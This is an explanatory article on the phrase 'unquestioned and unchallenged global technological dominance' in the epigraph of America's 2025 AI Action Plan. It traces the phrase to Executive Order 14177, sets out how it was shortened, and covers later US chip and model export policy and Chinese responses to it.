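# "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance": a phrase in America's AI Action Plan

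## Where the phrase comes from and what was cut

The Trump White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a policy document on artificial intelligence (AI), on 23 July 2025. Three officials signed it: Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Its recommendations fall under three "pillars", namely innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan contains more than 90 federal policy goals.

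A front page of America's AI Action Plan, before the table of contents, quotes Donald Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative for the United States. The words are authentic, but they come from an executive order issued six months before the plan, where they did not concern AI alone. The White House shortened them for the plan.

A quotation in that position is an epigraph, which sets a tone but is not part of the recommendations that follow. An executive order, by contrast, is a written directive from the president to the executive branch, based on powers that the Constitution or Congress gives him. Officials have to carry it out, though such orders usually end with a clause saying that they create no rights enforceable in court. The plan is not an executive order, as AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* points out, but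 the administration released three orders on AI alongside it.

"Dominance" is stronger than "leadership", which only means being ahead, even narrowly. A dominant power's rivals cannot successfully contest its position, and "unchallenged" goes a little further by ruling out even failed challenges. "Hegemony" is one state's power to set the terms for others, and in Chinese official usage the word (霸权) is always a charge of domination. In *Is there an end to US technological hegemony?*, an opinion piece that the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN republished, Hu and Chen (2018) applied the word to American technology policy years before the plan. "Hegemony" appears neither in the epigraph nor in the order behind it.

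### The order and the epigraph side by side

Trump signed Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025, three days after his inauguration. The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, published it as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The order sets up a council of at most 24 members to advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation. The council lapses after two years unless he extends it. The phrase appears in section 1, "Purpose", which gives the reasons for creating the council. The word "dominance" does not appear in the later sections, which contain the order's instructions.

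The passage runs to four sentences in both versions. The table breaks it into its clauses.

| Executive Order 14177, section 1 | Epigraph of the AI Action Plan |
|---|---|
| "Today, a new frontier of scientific discovery lies before us" | Same words |
| The frontier's technologies: "artificial intelligence, quantum computing, and advanced biotechnology" | "artificial intelligence…" |
| "Breakthroughs in these fields" could "reshape the global balance of power", create industries and change how people live and work | Same words as the order |
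| "As our global competitors race to exploit these technologies" | Same words |
| The "national security imperative" that follows from this race: "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Same words as the order |
| "To secure our future, we must harness the full power of American innovation", followed by three ways of doing so | Ends with a full stop after "innovation" |

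The first cut removes quantum computing and biotechnology. An ellipsis marks it, so a careful reader will know that something is missing, but not what. In the next sentence, "these fields" originally referred to three named fields, but now only AI is named. Because the words "such as" remain, "these fields" can still mean transformative technologies in general, though few people will read it that way in a document called an AI action plan. The same thing happens to "these technologies" a sentence later. As a result, technological dominance reads as a claim about AI in the epigraph, while in the order it covered a broad range of technologies, with AI as the first of three examples. The phrase itself is unchanged, including the word "technological", which is broader than the plan's subject.

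The second cut is unmarked. The epigraph ends its last sentence with a full stop after "American innovation", but in the order the sentence continues with "empowering entrepreneurs, unleashing private-sector creativity, and reinvigorating our research institutions". By the ordinary rules of quotation, this cut is worse than the first, even though it changes less.

The cut changes how the passage reads. The missing words describe how to achieve dominance by helping business and science at home, and they don't mention holding rivals back. In the order, a fairly conventional list of ways to support innovation immediately follows the demand for dominance, whereas the epigraph has only the demand and a general appeal. The domestic focus is no reason to think the longer text harmless, since both versions mention competitors and the balance of power. Nor is the cut evidence that anyone wanted to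 hide the means. The plan's first pillar discusses private-sector innovation at length, and a wish to fit the quotation on a page would explain the cut just as well.

The plan also gives no source for the quotation. It is followed only by Trump's name and the line "45th and 47th President of the United States", with no date or mention of an order. This is a strange omission in a document with footnotes. The first footnote, in the opening paragraph of the introduction, gives the volume and page of another order that Trump signed on the same day. The Federal Register printed the two orders in the same issue, about a hundred pages apart. AIP's *Week of Jan 27, 2025* (2025), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, also named two of the plan's signatories, Kratsios and Sacks, as co-chairs of the council that the uncited order created. So the text was easy to find, but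 who chose it for the epigraph is unknown.

### The order that commissioned the plan

The order in that footnote, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, led to the plan. Section 2 makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Section 4 gave the officials holding the three signatories' posts 180 days to submit an action plan for achieving that policy. The White House published the plan one day after that deadline.

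Section 2 of order 14179 is a better source than the epigraph for what the administration formally set out to achieve in AI. Order 14179 covers only AI, and its wording is plainer, without "unquestioned" or "unchallenged". It also carries more weight, because the sentence is a statement of policy and later sections tie specific duties to it. Besides writing the plan, officials had to review what agencies had done under President Biden's AI order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The sentence in order 14177 only gives a reason for appointing advisers.

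Neither order defines dominance. Order 14179 has a definitions section, but it defines only artificial intelligence. The order's title and first section refer to leadership, which the country must "maintain" and "retain", but the policy section switches to dominance without explanation. A later order from December, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead presents leadership as a means to dominance, stating that leadership in AI will promote "dominance across many domains".

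The documents are inconsistent about whether the United States is already dominant. "Sustain and enhance" implies that it is, while the plan's introduction describes a country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The epigraph's "achieve and maintain" fits either reading. The drafters seem to have used these words for emphasis more than to state a measured position, which is a reason not to infer much from the choice of one over another.

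### Earlier wordings

No known use of the full phrase predates 23 January 2025, but its parts are older. Most come from Trump's first campaign and first term.

The word "unquestioned" goes back at least to an April 2016 campaign speech, *Remarks on Foreign Policy*, in which Trump (2016) said: "Our military dominance must be unquestioned, and I mean unquestioned, by anybody and everybody." He was talking about ships, troops and the nuclear arsenal, but a few sentences later he described technological superiority as a source of advantage and gave artificial intelligence as one of three examples, alongside 3D printing and cyber warfare. The new administration put the line about military dominance into its official foreign policy statement in January 2017, as Quartz's *Donald Trump's America First foreign policy is now official* reported.

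The closest forerunner is Executive Order 13895, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2019), which covers the same subject as order 14177. Trump used it to set up his first-term science council in October 2019. Its purpose section is structured much like the one in the 2025 order. It opens with American ingenuity and past triumphs, presents AI and quantum information science as emerging technologies, and warns of fierce global competition. Then it calls for new ways of freeing research and private-sector innovation "to ensure American technological dominance". That sentence contains both dominance and the domestic means of reaching it. The drafters of the 2025 order split them into two sentences, which later made it possible to keep the first and trim the second.

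A year after that order, the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* on a national strategy for critical and emerging technologies again referred to "American dominance in science and technology". Such language was common by the end of Trump's first term. When President Biden replaced the council in January 2021, the White House's *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021) justified the new council on the grounds of evidence-based decision-making and did not use the word "dominance". Trump's order of January 2025 revoked Biden's and restored the older language in a stronger form, adding "unquestioned", "unchallenged" and "global".

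Similar wording was also going around Washington that month. The *Future Tech Transition Memo* (2025), written for the incoming administration by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, urged the country to "achieve and maintain a clear lead" in technologies that included AI and biotechnology. The order uses the same two verbs, but nothing suggests that its drafters borrowed them from the memo, and a clear lead is a weaker aim than dominance.

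After January, the White House does not seem to have tried to make the phrase a slogan. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025), refers to leadership and to remaining the world's "premier hub" for breakthroughs, but does not contain the phrase.

The phrase is also missing from the document where one would most expect to find it, the public letter Trump sent Kratsios on 26 March 2025. The letter set out Trump's goals for science and was modelled on the one Franklin Roosevelt wrote to his science adviser Vannevar Bush near the end of the Second World War. In *Letter to Michael Kratsios*, Trump (2025) asked how the United States could become "the unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies, wrote of rivals "pushing hard to overtake" it, and said he wanted to keep America's "technological supremacy".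 The letter shares the January order's themes, and its vocabulary is just as grand, but it never uses the word "dominance". Its list of technologies keeps AI and quantum science but replaces biotechnology with nuclear technology. The January sentence did not get a prominent place until July, when it appeared in the epigraph.

### How reports described the words

The page gives no source for the quotation, so people who wrote about the plan described it in different ways. The law firm Goodwin correctly called it an epigraph. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called it a preamble, Cybersecurity Dive called it a preface, and TAO Daily's *US leadership must be 'unchallenged'* called it a foreword. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Trump "wrote" the words in the document, and The Washington Stand presented them as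 a statement in which he had "reinforced" the administration's vision.

The words in the epigraph come from an order about a science council that Trump signed in January 2025. Calling the epigraph a foreword is misleading, because a foreword is written for the document it introduces. A reader who sees that label will conclude that Trump was presenting an AI plan in July and chose to speak of unchallenged dominance. The words are fairly his, since the plan is his administration's and he may well have approved the epigraph, but they are poor evidence of what he wanted to say about AI that summer.

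Some reports also dropped the ellipsis, the only visible sign of the cuts. GovCIO Media and Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance* both split the quotation at that point, attributed it to Trump, and resumed with "Breakthroughs in these fields". Journalists often split quotations this way, but here it left readers with no hint that the original had named anything besides AI.

The shift from technological dominance to AI dominance appears in the plan itself, so headline writers did not start it. The plan's introduction ends with "the President's vision of global AI dominance", and a White House press release the next day, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), announced "a new era of artificial intelligence dominance". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025), a summary for the legal affairs site Lawfare, also used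 "global AI dominance". These all describe the plan accurately, because order 14179 called for AI dominance.

Computer Weekly's headline takes "unquestioned" from the epigraph, which quotes order 14177, and combines it with "AI dominance", the aim of order 14179. Trump signed both orders on the same day, but neither contains that combination. The article's first sentence goes further, describing the administration as racing for "unchallengeable and unquestionable" dominance. "Unchallengeable" is stronger than "unchallenged" because it means that there could never be a challenger, not just that there is none now. TAO Daily's headline errs in the other direction by keeping "unchallenged" but softening "dominance" to "leadership".

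The plan's name has since changed as well. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" or "SI". The White House's web page of the administration's achievements, *Lead the World in SI*, lists the 2025 document as "America's SI Action Plan to maintain U.S. SI dominance".

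## What the plan and later US policy do about dominance

The words "unquestioned" and "unchallenged" appear in the AI Action Plan only in its epigraph. Outside the epigraph, "dominance" appears only five times in 23 pages of text. The table lists every use of "dominance" in the plan except two mentions of the National Energy Dominance Council.

| Place | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Epigraph | "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" | Technology in general |
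| Page 1 | "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" | The contest the country is in |
| Page 1 | "retain dominance in this global race" | What order 14179 called for |
| Page 2 | "the President's vision of global AI dominance" | The plan's objective |
| Page 14 | "America's path to AI dominance" | Electricity supply |
| Page 14 | "undermine U.S. AI dominance" | Adversaries' technology inside US infrastructure |

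The word "dominance" does not appear in the third pillar, on diplomacy and security, where one would expect it. The concrete problems that the plan ties to dominance are domestic, and both are on page 14, in the infrastructure pillar. One is that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. The other is keeping foreign adversaries' equipment out of American data centers.

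The phrase "arms race" does not appear either. The plan uses "race" in its title and throughout the text, and its only historical comparison is with the space race, which it treats as a contest the United States won.

The introduction is muddled about whether the United States already has dominance. Its first sentence says the country is racing to achieve dominance, but three sentences later it cites Trump's order to "retain" it. The third pillar describes America as "the global leader" in data center construction, computing hardware and models. A country can be the global leader while still trying to achieve dominance, but it can't retain dominance it hasn't yet achieved. The White House summary of the plan on its AI website keeps "achieve" and "global leader" and leaves out "retain".

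Other passages differ more from the epigraph. America's AI Action Plan concedes that adversaries "have raced ahead of us" in collecting scientific data. The epigraph doesn't mention allies, but the plan calls for "the United States and its allies" to win the race, and it says that America and its close allies together hold near-monopolies in parts of the chip supply chain.

### The measures that give the aim content

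According to the theory of dominance in the plan's introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Most of the measures that follow from this theory are in the third pillar.

The first is export. The White House wants to sell the full set of American AI technology, from hardware and models to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would collect proposals from groups of companies, and other agencies would help close the deals. The stated worry is that countries that cannot buy American technology will turn to rivals and come to depend on them. The plan does not discuss whether those countries might also worry about depending on the United States.

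The second is denial through export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed technology abroad. The plan's rationale is that advanced computing power enables new military capabilities, so adversaries should not have it. Officials would explore location-checking features on chips, monitor more closely how foreign buyers use them, and extend controls from the main chipmaking machines to their components. Allies should adopt the same controls and not "backfill", meaning sell China what American firms may not. For allies that do backfill, the plan recommends its most coercive measures, which are the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and secondary tariffs, which penalize a country for its dealings with a third one.

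The plan's section on international bodies is milder than its heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". It says that AI efforts at the United Nations, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and elsewhere have produced burdensome rules, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It recommends only that the State and Commerce departments argue vigorously for a different approach.

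The defense section is the closest in tone to the epigraph. It states that the United States must "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to maintain its "global military preeminence". The actions it recommends are mostly administrative: training staff, automating office workflows, building a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, and securing priority access to private computing power in a national emergency. Elsewhere, the plan calls for regular comparisons of how fast American and rival security agencies are adopting AI.

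### The parts that fit less well

The plan encourages open models, which anyone in the world can download and modify, including Chinese companies and the Chinese military. It describes these models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. That reasoning fits the ecosystem theory well enough, but it does not fit the chip controls, which are meant to keep rivals from gaining capability.

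The chapter on workers has little to do with rivals. It sets out a "worker-first AI agenda", with tax guidance for employers who pay for their workers' AI training, a research hub on AI's effects on jobs, and retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The plan also backs research on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, and acknowledges that experts often cannot explain this. It argues that the armed forces cannot rely on unpredictable systems where lives are at stake. By that reasoning, military use depends on the research, so the research serves the aim of dominance, though slowly.

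The plan's section on frontier models, the most capable systems of their time, conflicts most with the goal of unchallenged dominance. The White House wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, to test these models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. One reason is that the dangers in today's American systems are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have before long. This implies that rivals will soon have what America has now, which is the most realistic forecast in the document.

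### Exports and chips since July 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), the same day the White House published the plan. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications for named countries or regions. The government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The program serves dominance as the plan understands it, and the order's purpose section lists "our continued technological dominance" as a goal. The proposals must still comply with export controls.

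The decisions on selling chips to China are much harder to reconcile with the phrase. The administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025. Three months later it reversed the halt for the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Later that year it agreed to sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributed the deal to Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The chips went through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

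The scale of approved chip sales to China became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licensing records. The committee announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that applicants had asked for. These included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of firms that it alleges have Chinese military backing.

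The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*). In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China's own import restrictions were part of the reason. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China was letting in limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

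Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed chips in China in its third quarter. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping those chips, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle.

These approvals gave up some dominance in return for tariff revenue and sales, judging by the plan's reasoning about denying adversaries computing power. Huang, however, argued that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", and the ecosystem theory partly supports him, since Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips are building on American technology. But the plan recommends exports to allies and partners, and nowhere suggests selling advanced chips to China. The United States probably gave up little dominance through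 mid-2026, partly because of China's import policy.

### Controls on models and on remote access

In June 2026 the government applied export controls to an American AI company's models. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not restrict Fable 5 to US citizens, so it switched off the affected models worldwide. On 26 June the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, says no government had used export controls this way on frontier models before.

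While the controls lasted, they limited dominance more than they served it. They may have kept a powerful system from adversaries, but they also cut off allies and American customers, whom the export program is meant to win over. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

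These measures do not form a settled strategy. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to. Just Security called the order a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach. A Lawfare article described a broader and rather inconsistent shift towards "dominating AI by understanding it", in which the government looks more closely at what new models can do.

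The November 2026 rule on remote access is closer to the plan. It is meant to close a gap in the controls on shipping chips to China, which had not stopped Chinese companies from renting time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

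Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to networked data centers as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between linked sites. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule took effect on 19 November.

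This serves dominance in the sense of denial, but it makes exporting harder and slower, even though the government wants the world to build on American technology. Advanced chips bound for five sizable markets (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand) now need a license too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, because the bureau fears that buyers in those countries will pass chips on. The same rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The repeal came five months after Lutnick's letter and removes an export category for model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), which had given the government a standing tool for controlling models.

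### The meetings with Xi

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Washington meeting in September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported an agreement to open a line of communication on AI safety. But *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". The two sides would keep talking and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. Trump said he would leave AI regulation where it was, while Xi called for AI to stay "under human control".

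Technology restrictions were also part of the trade talks. A two-month extension of the trade truce appeared to push them into the next round, along with tariffs and rare earths, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Negotiating over the controls would mean negotiating over some of the dominance they protect. Washington tightened its chip rules just before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. There the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) put energy and nuclear risks first among the results. Such guardrails could limit how both countries compete, but nothing reported from the three meetings required the United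 States to give up its lead.

### The wording after the plan

Variants of the phrase are common in later official documents, but the full phrase doesn't seem to reappear. The order on exports uses "technological dominance" in its purpose section and "leadership" in its policy section, the reverse of order 14179, where "dominance" was the policy. A June 2026 White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a future in which the country "continues to dominate globally". The White House order it accompanied, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens more modestly with a country that "continues to lead the world".

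The closest echo of the phrase is in another fact sheet from that month, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ushers in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. One of its headings is "Furthering America's Technological Dominance". The achievements listed under it include the science council that Trump created in January 2025, but the fact sheet doesn't repeat the words he used to create it. Quantum computing was one of the two fields that the White House cut from the epigraph, so "technological dominance" has something like its original breadth here.

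"Leadership" is still the more common word. The White House page about its technology record uses "dominance" only in the line about the plan, but refers several times to leading and leadership. Even when it announced the November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the United States only as "the global leader".

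## How Chinese officials and state media have used the phrase

Chinese officials and state media do not seem to have used the phrase "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." No known article from Xinhua, the state news agency, or Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, quotes it in English or Chinese. Such an article may still exist, because Chinese has several natural translations of the phrase and a search for one will miss the others. Chinese writers have often accused the United States of pursuing technological dominance, supremacy or hegemony, but they have cited other evidence.

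Outside China, the phrase did reach newspapers. The Express Tribune's *The race to rule AI*, a Pakistani opinion piece, quoted it as the plan's own blunt language and concluded that Washington wanted to entrench American power. SETA's *America’s AI dominance race*, by a Turkish professor of international relations, made a similar complaint but took the word "dominance" from the first sentence of the plan's introduction rather than from the epigraph, where the phrase appears.

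### Global Times on the plan

On 25 July 2025, the Chinese-language Global Times published *美发布“AI行动计划”应对中国竞争* ("US releases 'AI Action Plan' to meet Chinese competition"), a news report with some expert comment. Ni and Wu (2025) wrote that the plan, though a strategy for American industry, was full of geopolitical intent to confront, restrict and suppress China. They based this on the plan's heading about countering Chinese influence in international bodies and on its proposals to tighten chip export controls.

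The plan's heading is weak evidence that the United States wants to hold China back, because the recommendations under it are mild. The Chinese translation is accurate enough, although 对抗 is closer to "confront" than to "counter". The chip controls, which are meant to hold China back, are much better evidence. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry's academy, told the newspaper that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and breaking World Trade Organization rules.

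Although the article is very critical, it describes the American aim more mildly than the plan does. Ni and Wu wrote that the United States wanted to consolidate its global leadership (全球领导地位). They also reported a former State Department adviser's view that Washington was closing enforcement gaps without adding sweeping new restrictions, to avoid endangering an interim trade deal. Neither the phrase nor 霸权, the Chinese word for hegemony, appears in the article. It is unclear whether the reporters missed the epigraph or thought export controls were more newsworthy.

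### The hegemony charge without the phrase

The charge of technological hegemony is older than the phrase. Hu and Chen made it in a 2018 article, which also predicted that America's leading position would "remain unchallenged for years to come". They used "unchallenged" simply to describe American strength. China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) has a section on technological hegemony whose title includes "Monopoly and Suppression". Hou and Lan (2024), in *AI influencing ties between China and US*, called the United States "the global hegemon" and accused it of using AI for its own advantage.

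Two more examples fall between the January order and the plan. In May 2025 *Washington cannot win tech race through suppression* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a Xinhua commentary about export controls on Huawei's AI chips, argued that the United States was keeping its edge through "suppression, not competition". In June Tang Xinhua of Tsinghua University wrote for China-US Focus that the United States was moving "to solidify its technological dominance". The January order also uses "technological dominance", but the term is too common to show that Tang took it from there.

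The closest match after July 2025 is *China champions global AI cooperation while US pushes for dominance* (Li and Li, 2025), a 20 November opinion article on China Diplomacy, a state-run website. Li and Li named the AI Action Plan and linked it to America's "anxiety of losing technological hegemony". They called the plan's export policy coercive because it pressed partner countries to adopt American chip controls. They quoted a line from the plan about free speech, but not the epigraph. They also argued that American companies keep their AI closed to protect US dominance. That describes their two examples, OpenAI and Anthropic, better than it describes the plan, which encourages open models.

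Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026), a staff commentary from 21 July, replied to Brian Mast, who had called the United States the superhero of global AI and China the supervillain. It accused Washington of a policy "aimed at preserving U.S. technological supremacy", which was the newspaper's own wording and not a quotation from any American. It cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government. Both restricted foreigners' access, but the government had lifted the controls on Anthropic three weeks before the commentary came out.

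Some Chinese writers don't treat the policy as Trump's in particular, so a quotation from one president would add little to their argument. The China Daily editorial *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026) described the separation of the two countries' technology industries as "a bipartisan article of faith" in Washington. Guancha.cn's interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), traced the pressure on Chinese technology from Trump's first term through Biden's presidency.

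"Anxiety" is a common word in these articles. Shao's (2026) Xinhua column *Beyond the "Sputnik Moment" mindset* describes American "anxiety over the perceived loss of tech hegemony". Experts interviewed by People's Daily Online attributed American warnings about Chinese AI to "concerns over maintaining US dominance in the digital era" (translated in East View Press' *AI for good*).

Global Times has also criticized the idea behind the phrase without tying it to Trump's words. In September, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reported Chinese experts' objections to seeing AI through a "winner-takes-all lens". It quoted a much milder remark by Trump, that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. In July the newspaper's editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) attributed the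 view that America must keep its lead at all costs to "some people in the US and other Western countries", though an order signed by the president would have been a better source.

### From "dominance" to "hegemony"

Chinese scholars differ on how far the American aim goes. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University security center, Xiao (2025) described the goal as keeping technological leadership and winning the global competition, and saw the same goal in Biden's policy. Xiao emphasized deregulation and the influence of conservative technology investors more than any plan to dominate other countries.

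Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, argued that Washington's goal had moved from relative advantage to "absolute dominance" (绝对主导). They reasoned that a relative lead was enough while the United States was a full generation ahead, but no longer guaranteed an advantage once Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to American performance with far less computing power. In their account, Washington therefore set out to lock the gap in place. Their evidence includes military spending on AI, chip controls and the US Entity List of organizations subject to special export restrictions, which had 3,163 entries by late September 2025.

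This argument is more careful than simply quoting the phrase and criticizing it, but it still depends on inferring motives from measures. A government that only wants to stay ahead could adopt the same controls. Lu and Cai also conceded that the administration's loud rhetoric could not be turned directly into policy, which is a good reason not to infer a strategy from an epigraph. They pointed out that the White House budget office had kept some risk management rules for federal agencies.

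Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"), made the fullest case for the word "hegemony". They argued that earlier administrations treated AI as a tool for national development, while Trump treats it as a component of national power, a display of his personal power and an end in itself. Abroad, they argued, he wants an American-led ecosystem that will consolidate the country's global hegemony (全球霸权地位) by making other countries dependent on American technology. They reasoned that chips and data centers are hard to replace once installed, so a country that buys the whole American package also accepts American standards and loses its say over them.

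"Dominance" has no single Chinese equivalent, and these writers used words of very different strength for the American aim.

| Chinese term | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 领导地位 | Leadership | Ni and Wu, on the aim of the plan |
| 主导 | A leading or controlling role | Lu and Cai, on the goal of US policy toward China |
| 霸权 | Hegemony | Lu and Cai, on American ambition; Cai and Wang, on the aim abroad |

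The closest Chinese translation of "dominance" in Trump's phrase would be 主导地位, which is fairly neutral. Using 霸权 ("hegemony") instead would add a judgment. "Unquestioned" could be translated as 不容置疑, which means that something allows no questioning and sounds a little more imperious than the English, or as 毋庸置疑, which means that there is no need to question it and so sounds more like a statement of fact. A Chinese article could therefore quote the phrase in good faith and still make it harsher or milder.

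A country could dominate technology without being a hegemon if it left others free to buy elsewhere and write their own rules. But the plan's ecosystem theory and its tariff threats against allies are about setting terms for others, which amounts to hegemony. Chinese critics who relied on the export policy and the controls therefore had better evidence than the epigraph offered.

They also did not mistake the phrase for a statement about AI alone. Xiao, Lu and Cai, and Cai and Wang all cited order 14179, the correct source for AI policy, although Lu and Cai wrongly dated it to Trump's first day back in office.

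### The contrast Beijing draws

The foreign ministry's first response was restrained. On 24 July 2025 its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said countries should develop AI openly and share its benefits, and not play up confrontation and competition. He did not mention dominance or hegemony in the reply that Ni and Wu quoted.

Two days later, China published its own plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It opens by calling AI "a new frontier in human development", and Trump's epigraph to the American plan also starts with a new frontier, though the likeness is probably a coincidence. The American text goes on to discuss global competitors and dominance, while the Chinese text refers to an "international public good" and "global solidarity". China also promises to help countries, especially poorer ones, develop AI suited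 to their own conditions.

Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quoted an analyst as saying that two camps were forming. Beijing almost certainly did not write its plan in the three days after the White House published the American one, so it was not simply a reply. However, Zhang and Chen (2025) wrote in the Global Times article *China issues action plan for global AI governance* that the plan responded to "the realistic challenges of global technological competition".

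At the Shanghai conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a new international organization for AI cooperation. *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the end of the 2026 conference. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping, speaking at the opening in July, called for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI so that it would increase human well-being. His language contrasts sharply with "unquestioned and unchallenged", but it is too general to commit China to much.

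Beijing used the word "hegemony" more openly at the United Nations that month. In a position paper on cyber governance, China urged countries not to "pursue digital intelligence hegemony in the name of national priority". The passages Tao and Sun reported do not name the United States, but "national priority" sounds much like "America First", and the experts they interviewed made the target explicit. A Global Times article from the same month, *Facing the questions of the AI era*, contrasted China's view of AI as a public good with its use as "a tool for hegemony".

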